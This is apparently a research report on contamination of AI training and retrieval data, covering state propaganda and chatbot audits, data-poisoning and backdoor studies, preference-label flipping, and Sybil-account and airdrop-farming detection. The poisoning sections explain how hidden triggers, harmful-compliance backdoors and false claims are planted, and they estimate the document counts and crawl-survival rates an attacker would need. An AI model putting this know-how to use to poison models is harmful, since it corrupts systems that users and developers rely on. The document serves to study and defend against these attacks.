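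That experiment added the articles at the end of training, to a model that had seen little Chinese, so the effect in a large commercial model could be smaller. Still, the commercial models showed the expected pattern. When raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, they judged the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose each version about equally often. This can happen without anyone intending to influence AI, since the Chinese state wrote the articles for human readers.

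### Weights and live search

Propaganda, like paid comments, can also reach an answer through live search. In this process, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software adds text from the pages it finds to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from both. A developer can quickly block a website from the search, but material in the model's weights is much harder to remove. Further training can change how a model answers, although DFRLab calls full retraining the only remedy, and Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that removing a specific influence tends to damage the model.

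Li and colleagues tested retrieval with questions about which country owns each of 251 disputed territories. When they gave four older models state media articles, the models' agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 setups, rose in 2 and stayed about the same in 6. Models also contradicted themselves more across languages when each question came with articles from only one claimant's media rather than from every claimant's.

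The Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions about Russian propaganda narratives, without web search so that the answers came only from the models' weights, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* Anthropic's Claude models did best, and Mistral's ranked in the bottom third. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers, which might have favoured Claude models, although disinformation experts had checked its grading. The ranking reflects all of a model's training, including any training to reject false claims, so it does not show how much propaganda was in each model's training data.

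### Why NewsGuard and the Harvard audit disagree

The claim that the Pravda network had already corrupted chatbots rests mainly on a March 2025 report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and 33% of the answers repeated them. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran their own audit for the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from two countries, four times each, and coded the 416 answers by hand. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to the Pravda network, but only four of these cited the links to support a false claim.

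Much of the gap comes from the choice of questions. NewsGuard asked only about false stories that Pravda sites had carried. Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's questions, wrote five equally specific ones from other Pravda stories, and added three general ones about widely debunked claims, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The NewsGuard questions produced 14 Pravda links in 160 answers, the other specific questions produced 20 in 160, and the general questions produced none in 96.

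Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics that few reliable sources cover. If only Pravda pages mention an alleged laboratory in Armenia, a search for it will return those pages. Results also varied by product. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, while ChatGPT and Gemini gave none.

But the choice of topics cannot explain all of the difference. Even if all 21 false answers had come from NewsGuard's five questions, the rate for those questions would have been 13%, well below 33%. Wording probably contributed, since Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral yes-or-no questions and say NewsGuard designed some prompts to evade safety filters. They also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or coding rules, and that it counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The delay may have mattered too, because by then NewsGuard's report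 gave chatbots a reliable source on the stories.

Neither audit shows whether Pravda has affected any model's weights, because the chatbots could search the web, and a link in an answer suggests the chatbot found the page by searching. Common Crawl held only 37 English Pravda pages in November 2024, so models in use the following spring can't have learned much from the network's English site through that archive.

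Data voids and deliberate campaigns are compatible explanations. When a propagandist invents an event, no reliable source covers it until a fact-checker responds. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network targets such gaps, because it copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. But copying on this scale will still fill many of them.

### Later audits

Three audits from 2026 support the view that the topic largely determines the result. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, using false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Miller's *AI Manipulation* (2026) summarises a study by the British think tank Demos, which looked at claims from one sanctioned Russian influence operation. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately asked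 about claims that mainstream media had not covered.

| Audit | Questions | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 10 chatbots | 33% of answers repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral questions, 3 of them on well-covered topics | 4 chatbots | 5% supported a false claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false stories, each with a neutral and a leading question | 6 chatbots | About 75% debunked the story |
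| Demos, reported by Miller, 2026 | Claims from one Russian operation | 5 models | 16.6% served the operation's aim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |

The percentages measure different things. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it named the source and added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers on contested or false claims. In the Demos study, 52% of the answers refuted the claims outright, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). A critical review, flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about invented stories roughly one time in six, but rejects the conclusion that Russia built the websites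 to manipulate AI.

NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, and counted a search as a failure when the only relevant results on the first page repeated the false story. By that measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both.

Blocking known propaganda sites may help only a little. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed (10 and 13 of 34), and the sample is too small to show whether the list affected agreement. Adding reliable text may work better. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher who studies political persuasion, told NPR that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are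 common and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers have also found that adding fact-checking articles to the training data can greatly improve models' answers on such questions.

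## How much contaminated data it takes to change a model

If a few hundred documents can change a language model, then even a small campaign is a threat. The argument goes as follows:

1. A small, fixed number of documents can change a model, however much other text it trains on.
2. Campaigns can publish that many documents.
3. Enough of those documents survive crawling and filtering.
4. Therefore, campaigns can change models.

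Good evidence supports each of the first three statements, but it comes from different kinds of documents and different kinds of change. Teaching a model to react to a rare phrase takes the fewest documents, but most campaigns want to change what a model says about a product, a country or an event.

### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Researchers had previously measured the share, which made larger models seem harder to poison because they train on more text. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, counting repeats. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the team mixed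 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training text.

Researchers implanted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, in models of different sizes. The models produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and wrote normally without it. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 contaminated documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

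The number of contaminated documents also mattered more than their share of the data for other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. Another made Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the second backdoor worked.

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so no filter could remove them. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that it can, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Applying the 250-document result to today's largest models is an extrapolation, because the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, while OpenAI's public training summary for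 GPT-6 Astra, covered in the first section, gives more than 10 trillion.

### Why a trigger is easier to implant than a belief

A model learns about a rare trigger phrase almost entirely from the poisoned documents, because the phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text. Adding more clean text therefore provides almost no counterexamples. When the poisoned documents instead make a claim about a well-known subject, the model also learns from what other people have written about that subject, which can weaken the claim's effect.

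A simplified model shows the difference. Suppose a language model repeats a false claim as often as its training text does. If n documents make the false claim and N documents contradict it, then

P(false claim) = n / (n + N)

Almost no documents contradict the planted response to a rare trigger, so the model gives that response almost every time once it has seen enough examples to learn the pattern. Other claims face more competition. If a model repeated claims in proportion to the number of documents supporting them, 250 documents making a false claim would produce it 0.25% of the time when 100,000 others contradicted it, and a campaign would need 100,000 documents to reach 50%. If only 50 documents contradicted the claim, the same 250 would produce it 83% of the time. Real models don't simply count documents, but earlier research suggests that the frequency of conflicting claims influences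 which one a model adopts. New and obscure subjects are therefore the most vulnerable, as they are in live search.

A trigger can be a dialect rather than a secret phrase. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) trained small models on prompts in African American Vernacular English paired with toxic replies. About 40 such examples among 4,000 ordinary ones made a one-billion-parameter model markedly more toxic towards prompts in that dialect, with a much smaller increase for prompts in standard English. Speakers of the dialect would set off such a backdoor by writing normally.

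### Teaching a model a false claim

Changing what a model treats as true usually takes thousands of documents. For *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested 24 false claims, each time training Llama 3.3 70B on AI-written documents that supported the claim. This model is much larger than any in the 250-document study. It typically began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. The 6,400 government-scripted articles that shifted a smaller model's answers about China, described in the previous section, fall within this range.

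The model adopted plausible claims much more readily than implausible ones. It easily picked up the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. It needed more documents to learn claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and what it learned remained fragile. A model trained on the gravity claim used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Making the documents seem more authoritative by adding well-known people and institutions did not change how well the model learned the claims, and neither did removing all names.

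These experiments used fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, and half of the documents supported the false claim. In pretraining, the same documents would be scattered among trillions of tokens, and later training could weaken their effect, so the number needed could be considerably higher.

A model can also repeat a false claim without using it consistently. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, 1,000 for each targeted country. In direct comparisons between the true and false capitals, the models favoured the false one at least 95.8% of the time on average. Each model then answered seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained a country's capital, and a fixed program used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The program picked the false capital only 1.7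 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did when the models were trained on true statements. But it also picked other wrong cities more often, so overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points.

Further training on the truth did not always repair this damage. In one experiment, a model had trained on false statements in place of true ones. After correction, it again favoured the true capitals in at least 96% of direct comparisons but won only 10.8% of games, slightly below chance. A model given the same correction without the earlier false training won 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the corrected model still won 82.7%. A web campaign is closer to this last case, because it adds text but rarely removes any.

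Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had reported legal action against 183 people and charges against 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. After training on the posts, a model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other 8. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text, about 11,000 times the share of poisoned documents in the training data of the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained.

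*Layer of Truth* (2025) describes models that gave a planted false answer and supported it with coherent but false explanations. With more poisoned training, they still gave the answer, but their explanations became repetitive and illogical.

### Getting enough documents into the training data

Publishing enough documents is easy; the Pravda network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Getting them into the training data is harder. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely comments added to other people's web pages are to end up in training data. They used saved pages from Common Crawl and the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

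About 3.4% of the pages had comments. When the researchers replaced existing comments with their own, the software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the new ones. Of the pages on which a comment survived extraction, 5.5% then passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The chance is only 0.13% partly because most pages have no comments. On pages that do, it is about 4%. At 0.13%, someone would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 documents into the dataset, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The true rate may be lower because they did not account for spam protection on live sites. It may also differ for other developers, whose filters may be stricter or looser.

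Even so, 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much text as the 250 documents in the backdoor study. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The type of content also matters, because some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the kind of nonsense text used for gibberish backdoors, which works with the fewest documents, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

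To see whether comments that got through would affect a model, they trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often each model rated a statement favouring the promoted brand as more probable than the same statement with the brands swapped. In the largest model, this figure rose from 52.5% to 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and to 71.5% when it made up 0.1%.

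For a model of that size, 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 short comments. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, it would be about 2 million comments. It is unclear whether the effect depends more on the share of planted text or the absolute amount. At 0.001%, the planted text had a larger effect on larger models, whose training data also contained more of it, so the absolute amount seems to matter. However, with around half a million planted tokens each, the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 11 points and a 150-million-parameter model by 16, so the larger model's size or its additional clean text may have weakened the effect.

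Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. In the largest model, the shift at the highest dose fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. More of the shift remained in smaller models.

The argument at the start of this section therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a campaign could plausibly teach a model claims about a subject with little other coverage. Nobody has shown that a few hundred ordinary posts can change a finished chatbot's answers on a well-covered subject.

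### Altered preference labels

Preference datasets are much smaller than web corpora, so a few hundred poisoned items make up a larger share of them. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr tried to poison preference data to plant a universal backdoor, which would make a model comply with any harmful request. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

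Later studies tested goals closer to an advertiser's. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) added preference pairs designed to make a model speak well or badly of named entities. After three rounds of training on the answers that the poisoned reward model scored highest, the language models gave the desired positive replies to at least 95% of test prompts for every entity with one dataset and for four of six with another. Negative opinions were harder to implant. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user can implant invented facts and false financial news using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, if the developer trains on that feedback.

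Which labels somebody alters can matter more than how many. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs after reversing some of the labels. They either picked pairs at random or picked those that taught the model most about safety. They then measured how well the reward models judged answers in safety tests and in ordinary chat. These are the scores for the smaller of two reward models, with one billion parameters:

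| Labels reversed | Safety, random pairs | Safety, chosen pairs | Chat, random pairs | Chat, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |

Reversing about 500 well-chosen labels lowered the safety score by 9 points, while reversing ten times as many at random left it unchanged but lowered chat performance by 5 points. A developer who monitored only chat performance would have missed the targeted attack. However, choosing which labels to reverse required access to the whole dataset and a reward model trained on it, and an ordinary annotator can change labels only on the pairs they receive. The study also did not include training a chatbot with the reward model.

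### Random and directed errors

As the first section showed, random errors shrink the gap between two answers' scores but rarely change which one is higher. Even randomly reversing labels preserves the ranking on average, as long as fewer than half are reversed. But a small share of errors can remove the usable signal on a subject if they are concentrated there. For example, if 2% of comparisons concern medical advice, reversing 1% of all labels, all of them medical, reverses half the labels on that subject and leaves no usable signal.

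Errors can follow a pattern even when nobody intends harm, for instance when careless annotators favour the longer answer. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared reversing preference labels at random with reversing them in a way that depended on the length of the answers. A model trained with plain DPO, which learns directly from preference data, ranked pairs of answers correctly 63.3% of the time with clean labels and 62.9% of the time after 20% of the labels were reversed at random. Length-dependent reversals of only 10% of the labels cut its accuracy to 51.7%, barely better than guessing.

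Methods that protect against random errors may not protect against patterned ones. In the same test, Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy preferences, scored 64.2% with 20% random reversals but only 49.2% with 20% length-dependent reversals, which was worse than plain DPO. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also treats deliberate reversals as a separate problem from random noise.

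Random errors also do harm. In *TLRS-DPO* (2026), reversing 20% of labels at random lowered plain DPO's win rate by 8.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares models' written answers. Perhaps the damage looks larger because this benchmark measures the quality of whole answers rather than the ranking of existing ones.

How many labels would an attacker have to reverse to produce a particular model? Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derive a minimum for DPO on a fixed dataset. They study a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. Training adjusts the weights by following a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would best fit the labels. Let g be the gradient of the clean data at the attacker's target model. Training will settle on the target only if the reversed labels cancel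 g. In this simplified model, each reversal shifts the gradient by at most 2β, where β is a constant in DPO's formula, so the attacker must reverse at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

labels, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. Since g is a sum over all comparisons, doubling the dataset with similar comparisons roughly doubles the minimum. This implies that the attacker needs a certain share of the labels rather than a fixed number, unlike in the 250-document study. The likely reason is that ordinary comparisons pull against the attacker's target, while clean web text says almost nothing about a rare trigger. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that the number of added preference pairs must grow in proportion to the dataset.

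The formula gives only a lower limit on the number of reversals. An attacker may need many more, or may find that no combination of the available labels produces the target. In real language models, the effect of a reversal also changes during training, so the limit doesn't apply to them directly.

### When clean data strengthens poison

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. Clarke and colleagues told a copy of the small model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the second copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for just as long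 on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists leave it unclear what the hidden German signal belongs to, because the number task and the name Michael always occur together. Training tends to attribute it to the task, which is the more prominent feature. The clean lists show the same task without the signal, so the model links the signal to the name instead. A simple statistical model expresses this as

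L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qk))

where L is the share of the trait that the model shows when the trigger appears, p is the number of poisoned examples and k the number of clean ones. The value q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while completely unrelated ones leave it at 3%.

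The experiments largely fit this account. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all prompts. It also disappeared when they replaced the clean lists with general instructions. Even with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor.

A similar effect appeared with more harmful behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant cheating on tasks, each with a prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. When they asked the model unrelated questions under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, for example harmful or hostile. When they mixed the examples with clean ones, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed close to that of the model before this training.

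These experiments show that training a test model only on a suspicious batch of data is not enough to establish that the batch is safe. They do not show that ordinary web text strengthens a propaganda campaign, because the language models were all small and the researchers fine-tuned them on data built for the purpose. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as templates or tags, before mixing data, though they have not tested this. Developers who do so should record the source of each item separately, because removing these features makes it harder to recognise which items came from the same supplier.

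## One actor behind many accounts

A Sybil account is one of many accounts that the same actor secretly runs. Such accounts violate the source condition for data integrity because each one poses as a separate person, and the independence condition because all of them express one person's view.

### Why accounts are hard to match to people

The term "Sybil attack" comes from John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files and run calculations for one another without a central owner. These networks guard against faulty or hostile computers by giving the same job to several computers, but this fails if one computer poses as all of them. Douceur concluded that, unless a trusted central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different participant, one participant can always pass as several, except under conditions that no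 large network can meet.

Without such an authority, a computer can test newcomers itself or rely on others it has already accepted. A useful test is one that a single participant could not complete for two identities at once, such as a hard puzzle with a time limit. But the test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants, rounded down. If newcomers take the test at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources to create an unlimited number of identities.

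If an annotation platform gives every new account a ten-minute entrance test, one person could pass it 48 times in an eight-hour day. That person could pass only once or twice if all applicants had to take the test at the same time, but a platform that recruits all year can't test everyone at once.

Vouching has similar problems. Suppose a network accepts any identity that q existing members vouch for. A group of q attackers can then vouch for any number of false identities, and so can a smaller group with enough resources to pass as q members. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can present a different identity to each separate group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, that allows 100 false identities. Kaito's use of "smart followers" to score accounts was a form of vouching with the same weakness, because farmers whose accounts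 count as influential can use them to follow their other accounts.

Douceur's proof covers computers that know each other only through messages. A website has a central owner, but the owner also knows users mainly through what they send, so the site usually relies on checks by others, such as phone companies or banks. Douceur warned that this reliance is easy to overlook and that an unrelated change elsewhere can undermine the protection it provides. Many sites rely on phone numbers, and there is now a large market for access to them.

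### What a fake account costs

Running Sybil accounts pays as long as the expected reward per account exceeds the cost of the account plus the expected losses from detection. If R is the reward, p the chance of detection, c the cost of creating and maintaining the account, and L anything else the owner loses on detection, such as a deposit, the condition is

(1 − p)R > c + pL

With a reward of $5, a cost of $0.50 and no deposit, an account is profitable unless the chance of detection is at least 90%. A platform can improve its detection to that level, or it can make accounts less profitable by lowering the reward, raising the cost or requiring a deposit.

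Most platforms send a code by text message to confirm a new account, and vendors with banks of SIM cards sell these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces an index that tracks their daily prices across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), a code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia in the year to July 2025, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM costs and photo ID rules. The global average was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.12 for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

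At these prices, codes for a thousand X accounts cost about $100. The full cost is higher because many codes fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and codes from another more than 90%. Much of the difference comes from the type of number, since platforms have learned to block the virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk. At a 21% success rate, a buyer needs about five attempts per account. The buyer must then give each account a believable history. This used to take a lot of writing, which an LLM can now do.

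### Airdrop farming

An airdrop is a free distribution of a crypto project's tokens, usually to people who have used the project. Airdrop farming means using a project only to qualify for its airdrop, often through many wallets. A wallet costs nothing to create and needs no phone number, so a farmer's main expense is the activity that makes each wallet look like it belongs to a customer.

*Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) estimates this expense for Hop, a "bridge" that moves tokens between blockchains. Hop's 2022 airdrop required each wallet to have made at least two transfers totaling $1,000 or more. The basic reward was about 330 tokens, worth $44 at launch. It doubled for wallets that had moved $2,000 and tripled at $3,000, with a further bonus for early users. A farmer could qualify many wallets with the same money by passing it from one to the next,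 losing only the fees.

Luo and colleagues examined 3,551 wallets, in 150 groups, that informers had reported and Hop had disqualified. They searched for chains of transfers that were made within 30 minutes of each other and differed in value by at most 1%. In 74 groups, more than half of the wallets took part in such chains. The chains became much more common in December 2021 and January 2022, when the press reported rumours of airdrops.

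If Hop had paid these groups, 104 of them (69.3%) would have made a profit, mostly under $10,000 each. The others would still have lost money, because they had spent more on fees than they would have received. Farmers often have to guess what a project will reward, and some guess badly. Groups that nobody reported may have been more skilful.

*Airdrops* (Messias, Yaish and Livshits, 2023; last revised September 2025) measured the share of tokens from nine airdrops that recipients sold on an exchange in their first transfer after the airdrop. The share was highest for Lido, at 65.75%, and this figure is the source of the widely repeated statement that recipients quickly sell up to 66% of their tokens. Lido's airdrop had only 516 recipients, one of whom received 19% of the tokens. The share was 28.64% for Arbitrum, which had 583,137 recipients, and 13.56% for DYDX. The median of the nine was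 about 44%.

Messias and colleagues attribute most of the sales to farmers, but honest users may also sell for cash, and farmers may hold tokens in the hope of a higher price. They also found that transactions per address on Arbitrum later fell to less than 75% of the level before the airdrop, while the number of active addresses stayed about 50% higher and the value of deposited assets rose by more than 50% and stayed there. More addresses with fewer transactions each is what one would expect from Sybil wallets, but also from an influx of casual newcomers.

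### How Arbitrum searched for linked wallets

Anyone can read every payment on a public blockchain, which makes linked wallets easier to find than linked social media accounts. Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and then records them there, published the method it used for its 2023 airdrop:

1. Collect the eligible addresses and their transfers on Arbitrum and Ethereum.
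2. Remove exchanges, bridges and other shared services, using lists from analytics companies. Otherwise, two strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange would look connected. The team also inspected some addresses by hand and removed those that many unrelated people pay, such as donation addresses.
3. Draw a graph in which each address is a point and each transfer of value is a line from sender to receiver.
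4. Draw a second graph with only two kinds of transfer: the first payment of ether (Ethereum's currency) into an address, which shows who funded it, and the last payment out, which shows who collected what was left.
5. Split both graphs into connected groups. Divide very large groups further with the Louvain method, which finds sets of addresses that have more links with each other than chance would produce.
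6. Look for known Sybil patterns, such as transfers within a group of more than 20 addresses, a common source of funds or similar activity.

A farmer might send ether from one wallet to thirty others, use each of them, and then move the leftovers to a collecting wallet. The second graph connects all thirty to the same funder and collector, even if they never paid each other. But if the farmer funds each wallet with a separate withdrawal from an exchange, the exchange is their shared funder, and step 2 removes it. The farmer can hide the collector in the same way by sending the leftovers to exchange accounts.

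In 83 of the 150 Hop groups, a single address had funded more than 80% of the other wallets, and in 46 a single address had collected from more than 80%. A search for one dominant funder would have missed almost half of the groups, all of which informers had found by other means. Similar activity was a more common sign. In 100 groups, at least 80% of the wallets had made nearly the same number of transfers.

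### Learned detectors and the 76% figure

Researchers can also train a model to recognise the patterns instead of writing them down. *ARTEMIS* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for Blur, a marketplace for NFTs, which are unique digital items such as pictures. Its model is a graph neural network, which describes each wallet by combining its features with those of neighbouring wallets. The model gives priority to wallets that traded the same item, so it can follow a picture that two wallets sell back and forth. In one case, two wallets had traded the same NFT 64 times. The model also uses the item's image and description, how long each wallet held its purchases, and the digits of the prices, whose distribution tends to differ when somebody invents the prices.

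ARTEMIS found 83% of the wallets labelled as farmers (a recall of 0.833), and 82% of the wallets it flagged had that label (a precision of 0.820). Among the 123,815 airdrop recipients, 4,808 were labelled as farmers. At the same rates, a search of all recipients would flag about 4,900 wallets, about 880 of them wrongly. Zhou and colleagues made the labels themselves with the help of clustering software, so the scores measure how well ARTEMIS agrees with an earlier detection method, not how accurately it identifies actual farmers. They recommend ARTEMIS as an aid for human analysts and say automatic use may be too aggressive.

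The problem with home-made labels is more serious in Kaczyński and Wiącek's *Airdrop Sybil Attack detection framework supported by machine learning* (2026), a study of the ZKsync network. Their system gives each account a score from 0 to 1, using a weighted average of four tests. One uses a graph neural network to assess the shape of each group of connected wallets. The others look for similar sequences of actions, wallets that appeared within four hours of one another, and unusually low use of computing power. The system marked 37,563 of 49,249 accounts (76%) as Sybil.

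Kaczyński and Wiącek analysed only wallets in connected groups of limited size. Their 76% figure therefore leaves out anyone who never exchanged funds with such a group, and it is not the share of all ZKsync users who were farmers. About half of the accounts had never sent a transaction and could not have qualified for the airdrop. A farmer probably sent small sums to many of these accounts to make one active wallet look busy.

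The labels also made a high Sybil count likely. One person labelled the real groups used to train the shape test, and called a group normal only if it met several conditions, including that it did not resemble a perfect star or chain. This produced 1,014 Sybil groups and 38 normal ones, and the researchers added artificial examples to these. The trained model then classified 1,529 of 1,565 ZKsync groups as Sybil. A person who shared the labeller's idea of a suspicious shape would probably have reached a similar total, but whether those shapes indicate Sybil groups remains untested.

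For the final check, Kaczyński and Wiącek labelled 85 Sybil and 13 normal addresses by hand. The system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.949. A program that labelled every address Sybil would have scored 0.929. The researchers had also used these 98 addresses to choose the system's weights, so the score does not measure how well the system performs on new addresses.

Only 342 of the marked addresses were on ZKsync's own list of eligible wallets, which the researchers take as a sign that their system made few false accusations. But an inactive wallet would be missing from that list whether or not it belonged to a farmer. The 342 wallets are more informative because they had passed ZKsync's own Sybil check, so either ZKsync missed some farmers or the new system accused some honest users. These wallets received tokens worth $270,000 to $300,000.

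### LayerZero's offer to farmers

LayerZero, a company whose software connects blockchains, tried to make airdrop farmers identify themselves. Almost 6 million wallets had used its system by May 2024, according to Haig's *LayerZero Tells Sybil Farmers To Out Themselves Or Face Airdrop Exclusion*. Much of their activity was probably for the airdrop. DL News' *LayerZero warns sybil airdrop farmers to self-report or 'receive nothing'* reports that daily transactions fell from about 300,000 on the day before LayerZero announced that it had recorded users' activity for the airdrop to about 150,000 a few days later.

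LayerZero gave farmers two weeks to confess and keep 15% of their tokens, "no questions asked". According to LayerZero's *Addressing Sybil Activity*, the company would then publish its own list of Sybil wallets, which would get nothing. After that, it would pay informers 10% of the intended allocation of any other Sybil wallet they exposed.

Whether to confess depends on the chance of detection. Let R be a wallet's full allocation and p the chance that LayerZero or an informer exposes it. A farmer who confesses receives 0.15R, and one who stays silent receives (1 − p)R on average. The money already spent on farming is gone in both cases, so it does not affect the choice. Confessing is better if

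0.15R > (1 − p)R, that is, if p > 0.85

A farmer who cares only about the average outcome therefore confesses only if the chance of detection exceeds 85%. At 50%, staying silent is worth more than three times as much as confessing. A farmer who dislikes risk would confess at a lower chance of detection. For example, the threshold falls to about 61% for a farmer who values money by its square root, so that four times the money is only twice as good. A farmer can also confess to only the wallets that seem most likely to be detected and stay silent about the rest.

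Luo and colleagues derive the same rule for any offer. If those who confess keep a share s, confessing is worthwhile only if they expect a detection chance of at least 1 − s. They add that each confession may make the remaining farmers more nervous. Suppose farmers put their risk of detection at 70% when nobody has confessed, rising evenly to 100% when everybody has. Nobody would then have a reason to confess first, but LayerZero's offer would become attractive once half of them had confessed.

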